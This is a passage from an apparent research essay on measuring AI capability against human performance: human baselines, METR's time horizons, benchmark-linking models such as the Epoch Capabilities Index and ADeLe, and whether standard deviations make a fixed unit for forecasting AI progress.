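| Bank customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

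The AI system, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, beat both people only at making slides. On three tasks it placed between them, and on the other three it did no better than the weaker person. Two people are too few to conclude much more, because a system exactly at the human median would, by chance, beat both of them a quarter of the time and lose to both a quarter of the time.

SDs aren't informative here either. On the invoice task the two people tied, so the estimated SD is zero and a z-score is undefined. On the customer calls their scores were 29 points apart, which might reflect a wide range of skill or one person performing below their usual level.

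It is also debatable whether these are human scores, because Srivastava and colleagues let the participants use Claude Code, a programming assistant, running the same Opus 4.8. The comparison is therefore between a person using the model and the model on its own. People may do such work this way now, but the comparison is little help in judging where the model stands among unaided people.

### What a review of 115 baselines found

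Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and found faults like these. Among the common ones, they single out samples that are too small and comparisons in which people and models were in effect doing different tasks. Their checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline is based on how psychologists, economists and political scientists compare groups of people. They have published the data from their review.

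The second fault is easy to commit without noticing, and *HumanVQA*, the 2026 study of benchmarks for models that interpret images, measured its effect. Its 153 participants answered questions about pictures under four conditions. People who saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and learned the question only afterwards got 66.9% right, compared with 81.0% when people read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked. On one benchmark, the choice of conditions changed the human score by 24 points.

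Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse of the picture, but only six beat the people who knew what to look for and had time to look. The second comparison is fairer because a model is normally given the question and the picture together. But a reader usually can't tell which kind of comparison a benchmark has made. Of the 49 audited reports that had a human baseline, 28 did not even state how many people had produced it.

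### METR's timed professionals

METR ran the largest effort to collect human data for AI evaluation. It measured time instead of scores, because METR's time horizons depend on how long each task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 800 human attempts, which METR calls baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. Contractors in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, made most of the longer attempts. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

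A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues had good reason to exclude failed attempts, because many people failed for reasons that would not apply to a model, such as boredom or a gap in their expertise. The payment scheme also encouraged people to abandon a hard task for one where they expected to earn more.

The rule probably makes the reference population more skilled as tasks get longer, because more attempts fail and the people who succeed are likely to be better than those who don't. On the shortest tasks, which take seconds, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. On HCAST, which supplies most of the longer tasks, 286 of about 460 did, and on the longest tasks the success rate was often below half. A one-hour task may therefore be one that takes a typical contractor an hour, while an eight-hour task takes one of the best contractors eight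 hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the horizons describe METR's top baseliners, and that weaker ones would have needed longer if they had kept going.

The human times for METR's shortest tasks come from its own staff, and those for longer tasks come from outside contractors. For a group of machine-learning tasks rated at eight hours, the contractors had a fixed time limit and could use AI tools. When METR (2026) expanded its task set, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five, leaving 26 with only estimates.

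Selection by success makes long tasks look shorter than they would be for the average contractor, while random error tends to make the longest tasks look longer. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates made without a timed attempt fall within a factor of four. The most extreme of these noisy measurements tend to be exaggerated, so the tasks that METR rates as longest are probably shorter than they appear. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% time horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Nobody has measured how far the two biases cancel.

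METR's timings are close to a distribution of human performance. In METR's error model, one standard deviation in a person's completion time is a factor of about 2.2. If skill explained all of that variation, a contractor one standard deviation above average would finish in a bit less than half the usual time. But some of the variation must be luck, and the figure leaves out everyone who failed. To separate skill from luck, METR would need the same people to attempt many of the same tasks.

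Familiarity with the work matters at least as much as general skill. On a few real tasks from METR's own codebase, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Members of a reference population of "skilled programmers" can therefore perform very differently on the same task.

Kwa and colleagues also estimated a time horizon for their human baseliners, using the same method as for models. It was about 90 minutes, less than the 110 minutes they found for o3, although people could be paid for up to eight hours on a task. They consider the human figure artificially low because so many people gave up early, which seems right. But it shows how much a human baseline can depend on what participants are paid to do.

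### Why the panels stay small

The most obvious obstacle is the price of expert time. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its method, calls both building tasks and timing people on them "super expensive". To compare the cost of people and models, Kwa and colleagues value an expert's hour at $143.61, based on a Google engineer's salary. At that rate, METR's 2,529 hours would be worth about $363,000.

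Recruiting a large panel costs much more when the tasks are long. A panel of 300 people on one eight-hour task would need 2,400 hours, nearly as many as METR used for its whole project. Putting 300 people on each of METR's 31 long tasks would take at least 74,400 hours, worth about $10.7 million. ARC Prize could afford 407 people because its puzzles took them 2.7 minutes on average. Tests of research skill are among the more expensive to run because their tasks can take a specialist a full day.

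A benchmark may also be useful for only a short time. METR released its expanded task set in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* already called the set nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The human data stay accurate for longer because people's abilities change slowly. But once the best models pass nearly every task, a detailed human distribution on those tasks can no longer show how fast the models are improving.

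Benchmark makers often don't need a distribution of human performance. *HumanVQA* points out that several published human scores were meant only to show that the tasks could be solved. A benchmark attracts attention when people do well on it and models do badly, and one high human score is enough to show that people can do well. METR mainly wanted to know how quickly time horizons were growing. Its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, and adding random errors to the human times barely changed the results. A few attempts per task were enough to measure that growth, but too few to show how much people differ.

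People who want to announce that a model has beaten humans have even less reason to look for a better panel. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) examines data from a study in which ChatGPT outperformed doctors at answering medical questions. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to be good or very good, against 22% of the doctors'. But the doctors were volunteers on Reddit, and their answers averaged 52 words to ChatGPT's 211, with some only a single curt sentence. Collins adds that people make the opposite mistake when they discuss whether AI should replace human judgment, because they imagine an ideal doctor and forget the range of real doctors. A proper distribution of human performance would correct both errors.

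Reporting rules could help a little. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why. But the standard allows developers to summarize human performance with the mean without further justification, so they could comply without reporting how much individual scores varied.

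### Google DeepMind's proposal for a broad sample

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing AI systems with a far larger group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. People and AI systems would get the same instructions and access to tools. The tasks would stay private to keep them out of the models' training data, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results.

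The result is a profile with one percentile for each of the ten mental faculties. If a system scored above the median on nine faculties and below it on the tenth, the profile would show a weakness that an overall average would hide. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are still missing for several areas, including attention, learning and social cognition, and that they are working with academic researchers to build them.

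This plan avoids most of the obstacles that keep expert panels small. Participants need no rare qualifications, and many tests of memory or attention are short, so a sample of several hundred or more is realistic. For questions about general mental abilities, a sample that size would be much better than a handful of graduate students.

It would provide much less information about experts. Burnell and colleagues concede that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full scope of human ability, and they would want further scrutiny of a system that reached the 99th percentile on everything. For rare skills, the sample becomes inadequate well below the top level of ability. A profession of two million people, the size Greenblatt used in his example, makes up about one in 3,000 of the world's adults. Even if the education requirement doubled their share of the sample, 1,000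 participants would include fewer than one of them on average.

Suppose also that everyone in the profession is better at its work than everyone outside it. A system that matched the profession's weakest member would then be at about the 99.97th percentile of all adults, and one that reached the profession's top 1% would be at about the 99.9997th. Nearly the whole range that matters for forecasting AI research would lie between those two percentiles, and a sample of a few thousand adults would be too small to distinguish them.

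## Estimating human levels from existing benchmark results

Recruiting a new panel is expensive, but researchers already have thousands of benchmark scores, including several dozen from people. However, hardly any of those people took the same tests. For example, the virologists answered questions about laboratory virology, while the San Diego group attempted the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Examination boards face the same problem when students sit different papers. One solution is item response theory, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, on a single scale.

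### The Rosetta Stone

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind adapted this idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, calculate the score that an AI model should get as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as capability grows.

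Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model A takes only this benchmark and scores 73%. Since σ(1) is 73%, its capability is 1. Model B scores 88%, which gives it a capability of 2. Model B also takes a hard benchmark and scores 27%, which is σ(−1). If the slope there is also 1, the hard benchmark's difficulty is one unit above model B's capability, or 3. Model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 3. Models A and C have no benchmark in common, but C's estimated capability is two units higher than A's, and its predicted score on the easy benchmark is 95%.

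The comparison depends on model B, the only model with scores on both benchmarks, and one such model is not quite enough to determine the hard benchmark's slope. If the slope were 2, the same 27% would put the benchmark's difficulty at 2.5, and the estimate for model C would also drop to 2.5. Scores from a second model on both benchmarks would determine the slope.

Ho and colleagues therefore dropped every AI model with three or fewer benchmark results. That left 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed WinoGrande, a common-sense test, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

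The paper acknowledges that a single number per model is a simplification. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The estimated difficulties of the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because most models still score near zero on them, where the curve is flat and scores provide little information.

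Epoch AI uses the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive. The index reports a range of plausible values for each model, and its scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. *Methodology* also shows that benchmarks with the same difficulty can have different slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

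The index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. In Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has an ECI of 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval overlaps almost entirely with the one for GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April. Epoch AI calls ECI values meaningless by themselves and useful only for comparing models, so a forecaster can't tell from a score of 162.5 how the model compares with people.

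### Entering people as if they were AI models

Nothing in the formula requires a test-taker to be a machine. In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, collected published human scores, sorted them into groups, and entered each group in the Rosetta Stone data as if it were another AI model:

| Human group | Capability | Position among AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | the best models passed it in late 2022 |
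| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | level with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | slightly above GPT-5 (2.81 in this fit) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | far above GPT-5 |

The group extended the trend of the best models and predicted that AI would reach the top performer's level in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

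These results leave out eight of the 38 benchmarks, including common-sense tests such as SimpleBench and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. With all 38, the average human came out above the domain expert, because a benchmark's estimated difficulty depends almost entirely on the scores of AI models. If most models fail a common-sense test, it gets a high difficulty, and ordinary people who find it easy get a high capability. Nine non-specialists averaged 84% on SimpleBench. If the benchmark's slope were 1, that score would put them 1.6 units above its difficulty, however much the models' failures had raised that difficulty. Skilled generalists mostly took hard science tests instead. On GPQA Diamond, people with or working towards PhDs in other subjects got 22%, less than the 25% expected from guessing.

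Missing data partly explains this. When the Policy Lab filled in guessed scores for tests the groups had not taken, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, though the average human still ranked too high. Leaving out the problematic benchmarks gives a sensible ranking of people, but it also removes tests on which people did especially well relative to models. The finding that models passed domain experts in 2025 therefore applies only to technical and scientific questions with definite answers. The Policy Lab acknowledges this limit and warns that such a score doesn't mean a model could replace an expert at work.

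The human positions are also very uncertain, because most groups have only two to four scores. The two scores for the top performer are both 90%. One is from the best player on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, and the other is from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who took the MATH benchmark. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, lowering a score from 90% to 80% lowers the estimated capability by 0.8 units, or about a year and a half of progress at 0.55 units a year. The ten-month interval around October 2027 therefore looks much too narrow.

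Some of the entries are questionable for other reasons. The committee of experts gets the pooled FrontierMath score, which overstates the human level. It also gets 79.6% on PRBench, a set of finance and law tasks, but that figure is how often experts agreed with each other. The Policy Lab also reclassified the mathematics medallist as a domain expert in its second mapping.

That second mapping, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, dates from late August 2026 and replaces the single capability with four. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four abilities, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. But only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs of the fit gave different answers. To make the runs produce the same four abilities, the researchers had to rank some of the human groups in advance and assume that each new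 model in a family probably improves on the last. The method therefore partly assumes that experts rank above generalists, so its results can't count as evidence for that ranking.

In six of the ten runs, the best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge, roughly level with skilled generalists on abstract puzzles, and just reaching that level on agentic tasks, which are long jobs that a model works through on its own. In the other four runs, the best models were still below the average human on puzzles but about to pass every human group on agentic tasks. Both sets fit the scores equally well, so we can't use the data to choose between them.

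The agentic placement is especially weak because the list of human scores has none for the three benchmarks that define that ability most clearly (GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro). The list also has no human scores from AI research.

### Rating what a question demands

In the Rosetta Stone, a benchmark's difficulty depends on which AI models took it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates each question by its content. Its method, ADeLe (from "annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to complete it.

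Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", with a written description and three examples for every level. Zhou and colleagues suggest that one well-known psychological test might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. In the test, Sally puts her marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. A language model used the descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings.

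An AI model then answers the questions. Its ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only those that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. Comparing the model's abilities with a new question's demands predicts whether it will answer correctly. For example, a model with abilities of 2 in logic and 4 in knowledge should fail a question that demands 4 in logic and 1 in knowledge.

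These ability scores don't change when someone tests another model, whereas ECI values can change. The *ADELE technical blog* describes the approach as defining capabilities in advance instead of discovering them in the scores. But the levels are defined by written descriptions, so level 4 in logic may not be as rare among people as level 4 in knowledge.

Placing people on the scales requires human results for individual questions. Analysts placed 13- and 14-year-olds using 183 questions from TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test. They used the share of students who answered each question correctly to define a hypothetical student who solves every question that at least 20% of real students solve and fails the rest. They treated this student as about 80th percentile and calculated the student's abilities much as they would for an AI model. AI models overtook the hypothetical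 student in 2023–2024 on all the skills the analysts could compare.

Real students are not that consistent. The 20% who solve a hard question are not all from the top fifth of the class, because good students make mistakes and weaker ones sometimes happen to know the topic. Schoolchildren are also far from the part of the human range that matters for forecasting research.

### Extending the scales to the whole world

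Romero and colleagues want a level to mean the same thing on every ADeLe scale, namely a particular share of the world's population. If a share p of all people would answer a question correctly, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, one person in 10 can answer a level 1 question, one in 100 a level 2 question, and one in 100,000 a level 5 question.

The data come from groups that have already taken tests, such as 15-year-olds in the international PISA study and adults in the UK Biobank health study. For each question, the researchers gave a language model the text, a description of the people tested and the share who answered correctly, then asked it to estimate what share of the world's population would do so. In one PISA question, 19% of students correctly calculated a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. To extend that figure to the whole world, the model had to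 account for young children, people with little schooling, and adults who have forgotten their mathematics.

Nobody can check the resulting estimate directly, so Romero and colleagues tested a smaller extrapolation. They gave language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or the students of one country, and asked for the rate among all participants. On ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points when using the subgroup's own rate unadjusted.

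The five language models' estimates did not improve on the unadjusted national rates on TIMSS. Their average error was 12 to 16 points, compared with about 13 for the unadjusted rates. The unadjusted rates also ranked the questions better, with a correlation of 0.83 against 0.53 to 0.71 for the models, although the two calculations may not cover exactly the same countries. The correlation between estimates and real results was about 0.59 in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but only about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues argue that the method is sensitive to cultural distance rather than randomly unreliable. Either way, this is a serious weakness in a method meant to describe the whole world.

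Language models do even worse without a real success rate to start from. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) asked several of them what percentage of American students would solve various mathematics problems, and the correlations between their estimates and the real percentages were between −0.14 and 0.14. Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, found that as language models became more capable, they treated most questions as easy. Much of the accuracy on ICAR probably comes from the human data in the prompt.

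An average error in percentage points is also a poor measure of accuracy on the hardest questions. If a language model estimates that 1% of people can solve a problem when the true figure is 0.1%, the error is less than one percentage point, but it shifts the problem by a full level.

The calibration suggests that ADeLe's original levels are not equivalent across scales. Romero and colleagues estimated a separate base for each scale. For volume, which measures how long a task takes, the base is about 32, so going up one level divides the number of people who succeed by about 32. For spatial reasoning it is about 1.26, so going up four levels reduces the number by only about 60%. These estimates come largely from school tests and short puzzles, which have few questions at the highest levels, so they are least reliable near the top of the human range.

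### Whether people and AI models find the same questions hard

A common scale works only if the questions that are harder for people are also harder for AI models. The evidence suggests a moderate relationship. *HUME* (2025) compared people with language models on 19 combinations of task and language, such as rating how similar two texts are, and found a rank correlation of 0.52. If scores follow a bell curve, the task that people find harder in a random pair is also harder for the models about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

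The figure is similar for competition mathematics. *RIDE* (2025) tested 35 AI models on 2,000 questions and found a rank correlation of −0.52 between how hard the questions were rated for people and the models' accuracy. The models were generally less accurate on questions rated harder, but there were many exceptions.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found less agreement. It estimated each question's difficulty from AI models' answers and compared these estimates with several human-based measures. On most of its datasets the correlation was weak or absent, and on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, it was sometimes negative. These results may understate the agreement, because some of the human-based measures, such as question length, only roughly indicate how many people would fail.

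The best models may also differ from people in which questions they find hard, even when weaker models do not. *The Shared Word* (2026) gave Dutch word puzzles to people and language models and counted how many of three human judgments were correct on each puzzle. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 47% of the puzzles with three correct human judgments and 18% of those with none, so the puzzles that were hard for people were generally hard for it too. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong. The researchers examined these puzzles but found no single cause.

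When the two orders differ, a person and a model with the same capability score can get different scores on the same benchmark. The Policy Lab's first mapping gives Gemini 2.5 Pro and a domain expert the same capability, 2.54, which implies that they should get about the same score on any benchmark. The researchers had to remove eight benchmarks to get a sensible ranking, so this does not hold for people and models in general.

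The estimated human level then depends on which benchmarks go into the fit. Adding common-sense puzzles raises it relative to models, and adding science questions lowers it. The date when AI "reaches expert level" therefore depends partly on which tests are included, and better human data on the same tests would not change that. Using several scales helps only if, within each scale, the same tasks are hard for people and models.

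## Whether a standard deviation is a fixed unit of progress

A forecaster who extends a trend of "1 SD per year" assumes that one SD is the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. If the step from 1 SD to 2 SDs above the median is larger than the step from the median to 1 SD, an AI that covers one step per year gains more ability in the second year than in the first.

### Ordinal and interval scales

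*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how much information their numbers carry. The numbers on an ordinal scale give only an order. For example, geologists rank the hardness of minerals from talc at 1 to diamond at 10 according to which mineral scratches which, so the step from 8 to 9 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences in the quantity measured.

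Percentiles need only an ordinal scale, but means and SDs need an interval scale. Suppose the five programmers in a reference population finish 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tasks a day, and three successive AI models finish 4, 8 and 16. Measured in tasks, the human SD is about 5.5, so the models gain 0.7 SDs and then 1.5 SDs, and progress seems to double in speed. Somebody else might count doublings instead and score the programmers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The SD is then 1.4, both gains are 0.7 SDs, and progress is steady. Each model ties with the same programmer on both scales, so its percentile doesn't change.

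We can't tell from test scores which scale is right. Economists usually assume that a rise from 400 to 450 on the SAT is the same improvement as a rise from 700 to 750. Jacob and Rothstein call this assumption entirely unwarranted in *The Measurement of Student Ability in Modern Assessment Systems* (2016). SAT scores roughly follow a bell curve because the test's makers scale them that way. They could have chosen a flat distribution instead, so the bell curve isn't evidence of how ability varies.

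Ryan Greenblatt converts exam percentiles into standard deviations, which avoids the exam's arbitrary point scale. But treating these as equal steps depends entirely on the assumption that ability follows a bell curve. Jacob and Rothstein discuss the same conversion and consider its results no more or less correct than the original scores.

Statistical models of benchmark scores have the same weakness. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a capability score from item response theory as an example of an interval scale. The Rosetta Stone model produces such a score. But we can replace each capability C with S = e^C and each difficulty D with T = e^D, and rewrite the formula:

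σ(α(C − D)) = S^α / (S^α + T^α)

The two sides predict exactly the same benchmark scores, so no benchmark result can show which side is right. The best AI models gain a steady 0.55 units a year when capability is measured by C, and 73% a year when it is measured by S.

Education researchers have run into this problem. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, rescaled American children's reading scores without changing anyone's rank. Depending on the scale, the gap between black and white pupils either started small and shrank, or started at zero and became significant. Later work cited by Jacob and Rothstein suggests that gaps at a single moment are fairly robust to rescaling, while changes over time are much more sensitive. This matters for measuring the rate of AI progress, which is a change over time.

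### Letting outcomes set the unit

The best reply is that predicting outcomes can justify a unit. Stevens thought most psychological scales were ordinal, but he accepted the practice of calculating SDs from them because it often "leads to fruitful results".

*The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (Bond and Lang, 2013) replaces each score on this kind of test with the average number of years of schooling that children with that score eventually completed. In the paper's illustration, a score of 11 predicts 10.6 years and a score of 12 predicts 10.8, so the point between them is worth 0.2 years of schooling. A point elsewhere on the scale may be worth more or less.

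A similar study of AI research could give several hundred researchers a test of research skill, then give each of them the same computing budget and the same few months. The investigators would record how much each person's work improved the efficiency of AI training. If every additional SD on the test brought the same average improvement, or the same percentage improvement, the SD would be a fixed unit for that purpose. For the unit to apply to AI models too, a model 1 SD above the human mean would have to achieve about as much as people 1 SD above it.

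Even this would leave some difficulties:

- The unit depends on the outcome. Years of schooling and adult earnings can produce different scales from the same test, and so could training efficiency and published papers.
- High scorers are partly lucky, so their later results tend to be closer to the average. If luck accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores, an extra point on the test predicts only 0.8 points of skill. Bond and Lang estimate this shrinkage and correct for it.
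- A score may predict success among people for reasons that don't apply to AI. Researchers who do well on the test may also be persistent or have had good mentors, and a model with the same score may have neither advantage.

Jacob and Rothstein call the approach promising but not yet ready for broad use. As a more modest step, they advise repeating an analysis with the logarithm or the exponential of the scores to see whether the conclusion still holds. Forecasters could easily do the same with AI trends.

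Another option is a unit that doesn't depend on people. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) asks AI models to continue sequences that follow a hidden rule. An item's difficulty, in bits, is the information needed to state the rule, given the visible part of the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to apply it. Each extra bit doubles the work of a systematic search for the rule, so a one-bit increase means the same thing anywhere on the scale, which also has a true zero. Across twelve language models, harder items tended to have lower success rates (a rank correlation of −0.79). But each doubling of search work may not correspond to an equal gain in research ability, and nobody can convert bits into SDs without human results.

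### Six orders of magnitude under two models

In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt puts the first-year jump in effective compute at about 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs). He assumes each OOM makes AI systems 1.25 times faster and allows three times as many copies to run. He offers two models of how much more skilled each copy becomes. In the rank model, its rank among human professionals improves 20-fold per OOM. In the SD model, it gains about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) per OOM, a figure based largely on the exam and contest results.

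In a profession of 2 million people, an AI system level with the tenth best person would be 4.4 SDs above the median on a bell curve. Under the rank model, one OOM divides the system's rank by 20, taking it from 10 to 0.5. Nobody can rank above first, so Greenblatt imagines several Earths, each with its own 2 million professionals. Rank 0.5 means being as good as the best of the 4 million professionals on two Earths.

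| OOMs gained | Rank model: level with the best of | The same in SDs | SD model: SDs above the median | The same as the best of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10th best on one Earth) | 4.4 | 4.4 | (10th best on one Earth) |
| 1 | 2 Earths | 5.0 | 5.6 | 50 Earths |
| 2 | 40 Earths | 5.6 | 6.8 | 110,000 Earths |
| 3 | 800 Earths | 6.1 | 8.0 | 900 million Earths |
| 4 | 16,000 Earths | 6.5 | 9.2 | 3 × 10¹³ Earths |
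| 5 | 320,000 Earths | 7.0 | 10.4 | 5 × 10¹⁸ Earths |
| 6 | 6.4 million Earths | 7.4 | 11.6 | 3 × 10²⁴ Earths |

Both models start from the same person and the same compute, yet they end more than 4 SDs apart. The reason is the thin tail of the bell curve. Far from the median, the share of people more than z SDs above it is roughly

e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π))

Because z is squared, each additional SD multiplies rarity by a larger factor. People at 2 SDs are about 7 times rarer than people at 1 SD, those at 5 are 110 times rarer than those at 4, and those at 11 would be about 40,000 times rarer than those at 10. The rank model multiplies rarity by 20 with each OOM, so each successive OOM adds fewer SDs, falling from 0.6 for the first to 0.4 for the sixth.

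Near the median, the SD model predicts slower progress than the other model, because a gain of 1.2 SDs from there improves a system's rank only about fourfold. The two models predict the same rate at around the 93rd percentile, and above that the SD model predicts faster progress.

Greenblatt suspects that the SD model predicts overly fast progress near the top of the human range. It implies that one order of magnitude would take a system from 1,000th in the profession to about 7th, while the rank model implies 50th. The slower figure seems to him to better match how long AI has historically taken to cross the human range.

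Above the human range he prefers the SD model, and his example is Go. He guesses that the best Go program anyone could now build with a large training budget would be 3 to 8 OOMs of effective compute beyond the point where programs first beat the best human. He also expects, though nobody can test this, that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Under the rank model, a program reaches that player's level only after 6.9 OOMs, which is too slow for most of his range. At 8 OOMs, however, the rank model puts the program level with the best player from 26 billion Earths, so the example counts against the model without ruling it out.

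Imagining many Earths makes sense only within the limits of human variation. Brains face physical limits, and Greenblatt guesses that nobody would be more than 7 to 9 SDs above the median without aggressive genetic engineering, however many Earths we searched. The SD model passes 9 SDs at the fourth OOM. Beyond that, an SD no longer describes any possible person, so Greenblatt treats it as an extrapolation of whatever underlying quality makes some people better than others. A profession of 2 million people can show the shape of the curve only up to about 5 SDs. The rest of the tail is an assumption in either model, and he notes that many other tails are possible.

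### The estimate from brain size

Greenblatt also looks for a rate in human biology. He takes one SD of brain volume to be about 12%, so about 20 SDs make a tenfold larger brain (1.12²⁰ ≈ 10). If each SD of brain volume brings 0.3 SDs of IQ, and if brain volume corresponds to training compute, then

20 SDs of volume × 0.3 = 6 SDs of IQ per OOM

His range is 2 to 6 standard deviations per order of magnitude, well above the figure of about 1 from exams. His estimate depends on four premises, and only the first is reasonably firm.

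1. **The correlation is about 0.3 (somewhat high).** Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found 0.24. Even that is probably a little inflated, because researchers tend to publish stronger results. The most extreme ways of analyzing the data gave 0.10 and 0.37. A review, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, reports 0.276 in a single sample of 18,426 British adults. A correlation of 0.24 would lower Greenblatt's 6 SDs to about 5, and 0.10 would lower it to 2.

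2. **A bigger brain causes the higher IQ (weak).** Greenblatt himself warns that genes and ageing may affect both. There is some evidence for a causal link. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length*, which uses genetic differences as a natural experiment, found that a genetic tendency to a larger head in infancy goes with better test results. But size is clearly not all that matters. The University of Vienna's *Larger brains do not lead to high IQs* notes that men have larger brains than women without scoring higher on IQ tests overall, and that people with megalencephaly, a condition that enlarges the brain, typically score below average.

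3. **The relationship holds for a tenfold increase (very weak).** Someone 3 SDs above the average brain volume has a brain only about twice as big as someone 3 SDs below it. The human data therefore cover about 0.3 OOMs, and the estimate extends them to a full OOM, far beyond any human brain.

4. **Brain volume corresponds to training compute (weak).** A bigger brain doesn't come with more experience to learn from, whereas developers usually give a bigger model more data. If a tenfold larger brain is like a tenfold larger model with ten times the data, it corresponds to 100 times the compute, and the estimate halves to 3 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt also considers that connections between neurons may increase faster than volume. If a 12% larger brain has 19% more of them, he puts the result at 5 SDs per OOM, though his own method gives about 4.

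AI Impacts has a more basic objection to reasoning from differences between people. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if the human brain were very hard to improve. Similarly, the fact that breaking a random part can make a machine worse doesn't show that adding a part would improve it. If lower scores partly reflect harmful mutations, the human correlation is a poor guide to the benefit of extra compute.

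Greenblatt gives the whole calculation little weight, but it does raise his best guess somewhat. The guess would be safer without it.

### Whose standard deviation

An SD also changes size with the reference population. Suppose a skill follows a bell curve among all adults, and a profession consists of everyone at least 2 SDs above the adult mean, about one adult in 44. The profession's median member is 2.28 SDs above the adult mean. A model that starts there and gains 1 SD on the adult scale reaches 3.28 SDs, a level that only 2.3% of the profession exceeds. By the percentile method, it has gained 2 SDs within the profession. So "1 SD per year" among adults and "2 SDs per year" among professionals can describe the same progress.

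Real professions select less strictly and for more than one skill, so the difference is usually smaller than in the example. It still affects Greenblatt's rate for professions, which draws partly on SAT scores, though he doubts it matters much compared with his other sources of error. In the example it doubles the rate, which is a bigger change than going from 1 to 1.2 SDs per OOM, the two figures he gives.

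Jacob and Rothstein advise researchers to standardize scores on the broadest possible population and to allow for differences between populations when comparing studies. A forecaster of AI research needs a narrower population, but should at least state which one and use it throughout.

### What an extra SD is worth

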